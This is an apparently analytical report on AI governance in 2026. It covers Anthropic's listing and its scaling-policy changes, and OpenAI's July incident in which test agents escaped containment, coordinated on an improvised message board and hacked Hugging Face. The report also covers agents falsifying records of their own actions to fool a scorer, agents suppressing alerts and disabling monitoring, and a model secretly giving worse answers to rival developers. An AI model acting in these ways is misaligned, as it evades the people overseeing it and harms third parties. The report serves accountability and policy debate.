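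The document also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic nevertheless played down the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his reading, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, said any slowdown had to be industry-wide, and told investors it would lose to competitors unless it used AI to build better AI. A month later, it delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

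ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because of the public benefit duty. Any discount was too small to hinder the sale. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 19 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which makes the valuation more than 20 times annualised revenue. The shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, according to the Associated Press, and closed at $88.91 on the second. Fortune reported that they fell below $83 within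 a week but were about 45 per cent above that price by 4 December, after the company announced its delay.

Buyers may have thought the trust would protect the company from expensive mistakes, or that it would never cost them much. They may also have cared little about votes. Lichtenberg cites data compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference may arise because successful founders find it easier to demand extra votes, but investors who see such returns have little reason to refuse.

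The listing has also made it harder for investors to pressure Anthropic by withholding money. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, including proceeds from shares it sold privately to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other technology companies. But it has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay for these mainly from revenue or new funding, so its managers have a strong reason to keep customers and investors happy, even though neither group can outvote them.

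### Could markets reward caution?

Some of that pressure could favour safety. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants to know that the agent won't leak or destroy them. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, lists keeping users' trust among Anthropic's main hurdles, but does not consider regulation a hurdle. Nolan similarly wrote that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run. If customers will pay more for a careful developer's products, investors can want caution purely for profit.

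Disclosure duties might strengthen this effect by helping investors and customers identify careful companies. The British rule on reporting emissions is an encouraging precedent, but outsiders can compare emissions from year to year, and there is no equivalent measure for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Current disclosures are also poor. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, and almost none acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

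The law also gives companies more reason to disclose risks than to reduce them. A company that warns investors its models could cause a catastrophe has protected itself against a claim that it hid the risk, even if it then does nothing to lower it.

Customers' trust is a stronger incentive, but it mainly covers failures that customers would notice and suffer from. For example, a bank will leave a developer whose model leaks its data, but it has much less reason to leave if the model does the bank's work very well and gives slightly too much help to someone building a weapon.

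## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

Customers and investors rarely see how a developer tests a model before release. A published promise gives them a standard to check the company against. Staff can cite the promise when a manager wants to skip a test, customers can ask for proof that the company has kept it, and journalists can report a breach without first arguing about what a responsible company would do. In California, large developers can also be fined under SB 53 for breaking their own published frameworks.

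In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it withdrew that promise.

### The 2023 policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

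Each level had its own safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. Before it released one, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model. If Anthropic could not meet these requirements in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

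Anthropic planned its tests to catch a model before it became dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency, and it aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger them, but it would be tested again by 396 units, before it reached 600.

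The policy gave Anthropic almost no room to use competitors' behaviour as an excuse for breaking its commitments. Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* claims that the policy always let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them, but this exception was much narrower. The policy's main weakness was that Anthropic's board could amend all of it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

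### How the promise changed

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment to pause but made the tests less precise. According to Anthropic's record of the changes, it extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic also admitted that under the old version it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that in one area it had not designed them around the sixfold margin because its methods could not make such exact predictions. The new version was stricter in one respect, since it required Anthropic to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below.

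Anthropic also changed two other commitments shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define its level 4 tests before training a level 3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. On 14 May 2025 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard, and later that month it applied level 3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that insider theft adds little to the risks that level 3 covers. Both reasons are defensible, but the timing shows how easily a company can change its own rules just before they apply.

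In that May version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised to "pause training" if a new model needed level 3 security that was not ready. But a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

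Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Of the stricter measures, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, in only two situations:

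- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

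Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all close to building a highly capable model, and one competitor is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic could continue even if its own safeguards were inadequate, but it would have to explain its reasoning in a published risk report. If the competitors' conduct played a major role in the decision, the board and the trust would have to approve that report. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this did not commit it to pausing.

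### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while others continue, it says, the least careful ones determine how fast development goes and the careful company loses its influence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

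In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable attackers' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic also said its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show the risk was low, but passing them did not prove the risk was high.

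Ambiguous tests are a particular problem when the result can stop a company. If staff know that a positive result would halt training until the company had safeguards that nobody can build, they have a reason to interpret doubtful evidence as negative, or to define the safeguards loosely enough for the company to meet them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, including that threshold.

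A company could also deal with this pressure by letting an independent body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That would keep the promise to pause but take the decision away from people who would suffer from a pause. It would not solve the problem of competitors, but Anthropic knew about that problem in 2023 and had explicitly refused to treat competitors' conduct as an excuse.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In a closer reading of the text, he goes further and says nothing in the new policy is a commitment. This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic did commit to regular risk reports and to delays in the two situations above. But he is right that almost every expensive measure now depends on what competitors do or on Anthropic's own judgement.

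GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it considers an honest limit better than a promise the company would not keep. But it warned that other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too.

### What the change cost

Withdrawing the promise cost Anthropic very little money. It raised $30 billion that month, and its valuation more than doubled by June. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, had already cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0, and to 1.7 in October 2025. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the lower grades were public during later funding rounds and had no visible effect on the price.

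The change damaged Anthropic's reputation among people who had believed the promise. One longtime critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses resisting the sirens. On a prediction market, the estimated chance that Anthropic would ever pause fell from about a third when the policy was new to about 2 per cent by June 2026. Anthropic's six-week delay that November suggests forecasters may have been too pessimistic about what it would do voluntarily.

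### Whether the promise changed what Anthropic did

The best evidence that the Responsible Scaling Policy constrained Anthropic comes from May 2025, when the company could not rule out that its new model would help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon. The policy required Anthropic to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, so the company tightened security and added classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers. The company has an interest in praising its own policy, and it might have built them anyway, as some competitors not bound by it did. But the policy set a deadline and made the safeguards a condition of release.

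Anthropic also describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable. The promise therefore worked when it was affordable to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to do anything much harder.

The safeguards Anthropic did adopt also had problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, points to an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

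Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was worried about cyberattacks. Version 3.0 of its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks and did not require Anthropic to withhold the model, so the decision is limited evidence that the policy was effective.

Published documents can also expose a practice that outsiders then force a company to change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the accompanying technical document that the model would secretly give worse answers if it judged that someone was using it to develop a rival frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible to users, but kept the restriction.

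### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new policy's most important threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could bring every other danger sooner. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

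METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read both the public and private versions of the report. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it had advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public version therefore understated how close Anthropic was to the threshold, although "less than two" may have been literally true.

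This weakens the argument that removing the automatic pause would make a company's assessments more candid. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had also criticised the first risk report, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes to that report, and METR reviewed those too, so outside scrutiny at least improved Anthropic's explanation.

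The public cannot properly check METR's conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, remained public and was reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

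*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress. METR's findings may have prompted the announcement, but so may the risk of lawsuits over a misleading prospectus.

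The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. A model that crossed it would have required at least security against theft by states. If Anthropic had made the same finding under that policy, it would have needed to provide that security, stop, or use the footnote about competitors. The promise it withdrew in February might therefore have become hard to keep within nine months. Defenders of the change can reply that under the old policy Anthropic might never have announced that it had met the threshold.

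### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of the first RSP, and other companies followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

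The grades assess only companies' written policies, and they predate Anthropic's version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept their commitments. Several also measured their own risk against that of competitors. If every company may lower its safeguards to match a careless competitor, that competitor can end up setting the standard for all of them.

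OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had such a clause since April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The framework has influenced at least one decision, since OpenAI paused some training and testing in August 2026 when its Astra model approached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. But Not For Private Gain found that by September OpenAI had not updated the framework in 17 months, despite saying it would review it at least once a year. OpenAI had left the safeguards for critical models to a later update and classified Astra as critical before writing that update.

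In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases rather than those it uses internally. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the Preparedness Framework, but in the newer document it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

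OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for violating its newer document. The company published it three months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law by violating the Preparedness Framework. No public evidence shows that the accusation prompted the new document, but any company facing fines for broken promises has a reason to put fewer promises in the document the law covers. Anthropic also uses a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes the RSP as voluntary.

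## The response to OpenAI's July 2026 security breach

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI's compliance framework for SB 53 mostly covers models that it releases. Regulators, legislators and outside experts responded, but many of their powers were designed for released products or for injuries and were poorly suited to an internal test.

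### From the first warnings to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the open internet.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, during earlier training runs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test that were exchanging messages through a shared software service and using it to move through the network. The on-call team advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

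A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered, although the internal team had seen some of them in May.

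The agents were back on the internet the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them used a new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. By 13 July they had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July.

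OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had attacked its internal network for six days. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its role the next day. The California Attorney General says in a complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Even on OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI detected the activity.

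OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company had not run such monitors on these tests.

OpenAI assigned its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, to oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

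### Why SB 53 did not apply

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such deception and the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The breach clearly fell short of the threshold for injuries, and no one has reported damage close to the $1 billion that the law treats as catastrophic.

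How the rule on deception applies is less clear. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that roughly 7 per cent of the records it examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to read those records. A prosecutor could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, but would have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. METR published these findings 16 days after Snow spoke.

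The emergency office told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every security incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible for an ordinary theft of customer data, but harder to defend when a developer loses control of its own models, which is one of the dangers listed in the law. SB 53 also did not require reports of similar but smaller incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or of a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger version of the law.

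A federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure has a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down its most powerful models, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran cited the breach as a reason for the bill, but their draft predated OpenAI's disclosure. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

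### The attorneys general and Congress

In a letter to Sam Altman on 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it could run one safely. They did not ask OpenAI to hand over records, and they would have needed a court order to enforce the request to stop. All fifteen were Republicans, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, so OpenAI faced pressure from both parties.

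Two of the fifteen are known to have gone further. Iowa included a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents when eight states sued the company in October. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena for documents and an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The investigation had produced no known findings by early December.

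California has gone furthest. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, and his office reported serving a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment that could not contain them. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

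Bonta also wants civil penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled. Because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, it could in theory face a penalty far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. A court order governing how it tests models might hurt it more than any fine.

During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. OpenAI's technical report did not make this clear. Some of those cases may have been trivial, but Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of them all and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. His office can already question OpenAI's senior staff every quarter under the 2025 restructuring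 agreement, but if his account is right, those meetings did not give him the information he needed.

OpenAI says that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and that he is singling it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. Other companies' models have also escaped from tests, though none is known to have attacked another company on this scale. The case had barely begun by early December.

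Congress has achieved less. Mission Local reported in September that members had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A letter from individual members has no legal force, and a committee subpoena normally needs the approval of the chair or a majority of the committee. Democrats will choose the chairs from January, so OpenAI could then find it harder to refuse.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

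The most detailed outside account of the breach came from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and interviewed nine researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions.

They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

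OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR wrote that, except where indicated, nothing important to the report's conclusions had been removed. METR accepted no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that this had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

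OpenAI responded to METR's complaints about missing data by inviting the team back twice and supplying a far larger set of the agents' records for the final visit. This produced good evidence about the agents but almost none about the managers. No independent investigator has publicly explained what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Bonta's lawsuit is now the most likely way for the public to learn about them.

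### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut off research access to the unreleased model that had led the attack and tightened its network security, which slowed its research somewhat. On 18 August it announced a larger slowdown. Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that the company would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It attributed the slowdown to the breach and to early signs that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

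Under a new rule, staff who receive the most severe kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the presumption staff applied on 27 June. OpenAI also began requiring that its stronger models' written reasoning be monitored whenever those models use tools in tests or reinforcement learning.

The second pause had a separate cause. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves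 from research to staff use, and another before release.

These measures have not ended the problem. In early October, according to Boone, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will work inside the company, as six METR staff already do at Anthropic. The table compares these arrangements with the summer inquiry, using OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

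| | Inquiry into the breach | OpenAI's embedded assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days, seven questions | A scope agreed with each organisation | Similar to an employee's |
| Company's power over publication | Can remove any non-public information | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |

Anthropic's terms are the most generous, although its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, which suggests that even a "narrow" redaction can remove a great deal.

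### Outside pressure or OpenAI's own alarm

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the breach, because Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to law enforcement, and an investigation might have led to OpenAI anyway. By contrast, the German incident happened in May, but the public learned of OpenAI's connection to it only in September, from Reuters. OpenAI may not have understood that incident at the time, but the contrast suggests that a victim going public does more to prompt disclosure than a reporting law that does not apply.

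OpenAI seems to have slowed down in August mainly because its own findings alarmed it. It paused training, whereas the attorneys general had asked it two weeks earlier to stop a type of hacking test. The warning about Astra came from OpenAI's own assessment, and its new safeguards closely match the failures its engineers had found. Outside pressure may still have affected the timing, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and fifteen attorneys general had just promised "decisive action".

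The September pause is better evidence that the company had changed. In May and June, staff saw agents getting around their restrictions, but work continued. In September, OpenAI stopped its most advanced work for eleven days over a model's limited access to the internet. No outsider is known to have requested the pause, and California's subpoena arrived near its end. The breach had apparently made OpenAI much less willing to continue after a warning.

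OpenAI describes both pauses as costly, reporting "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from the August measures. But they are weak evidence that accountability constrained the company, because they were short and no court, regulator or investor has been shown to have forced either one.

Outside influence is easier to see in the decision to admit assessors. In September, Altman committed OpenAI to admitting them, just after Amodei had done the same for Anthropic and while a researcher's resignation was drawing attention to both companies. OpenAI had already invited METR in for the summer inquiry, so it may not have needed much persuading.

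Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, though no authority had ordered it to. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach. The bill's text mostly supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The breach involved both, and the bill's definition of an incident made no exception for tests. OpenAI does not publish how much computing power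 it uses for each model, but models this advanced would very probably have met the bill's size threshold.

The requirement open to dispute is an increased risk of a critical harm, which generally meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Agents that can escape a test and break into a real company could plausibly do that much damage elsewhere. OpenAI could have answered that these agents were only cheating on a test and did not come close to causing a catastrophe. The attorney general would have had the better argument but might still have lost.

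A report in July would have added little, because OpenAI told the public within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack. A report in May or early July could have mattered much more, because officials might have questioned the decision to resume testing. The 72-hour reporting period would have started once OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident had occurred. But staff who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June would probably not have reported it as a step towards catastrophe.

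Wiener did not claim that the bill would have prevented the breach, and its text gives limited support for such a claim. The bill would have banned some uses of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but not training or evaluation. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but OpenAI was able to stop its tests in June and chose not to.

The yearly audit would have had a better chance. If OpenAI's safety plan had promised to monitor its tests, an independent auditor might have noticed that some of them had no monitoring. Calvin makes a similar argument for mandatory audits, though he campaigned for the bill. SB 1047 would also have exposed OpenAI to a much larger fine than SB 53 does, if a court had found that the company harmed Hugging Face's property by breaking its duties.

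The bill's opponents have not publicly changed their minds. Newsom's spokesperson replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Legislators can amend SB 53, but that does not answer the complaint that the law failed to apply when it was first needed. The eight members of Congress who urged a veto in 2024 had called the bill's dangers hypothetical. The breach killed no one, so it does not confirm the worst of those dangers, but developers can no longer call losing control of an AI agent hypothetical.

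Most of the eight declined to comment to Mission Local or did not respond. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna still prefers federal regulation and wants a national AI safety institute with power over reinforcement learning, which he blames for the breach. A national regulator could set the same rules for every American developer, which California cannot do. But Congress has not created one in the two years since the veto, which weakens his case.

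## The US government's 2026 disputes with Anthropic

The United States has no national AI regulator, and in 2026 the executive branch twice used older laws against Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain after it refused to lift two limits on military use of its models. The Commerce Department later made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

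### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model chooses a target and launches a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

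In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons on its own, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

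Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later raised a more practical objection, saying the company's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. If he was right, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander in combat cannot wait for a supplier's permission.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal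 agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns. In January he had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so competitors signing new contracts would have to accept the term Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Some OpenAI and Google employees later supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the disputed uses, but the Pentagon still had another supplier.

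### What the designation does

A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers an agency's information technology more generally. Under either law, the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company and stop its contractors from using that company as a subcontractor. Officials also ordered staff to remove Claude from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

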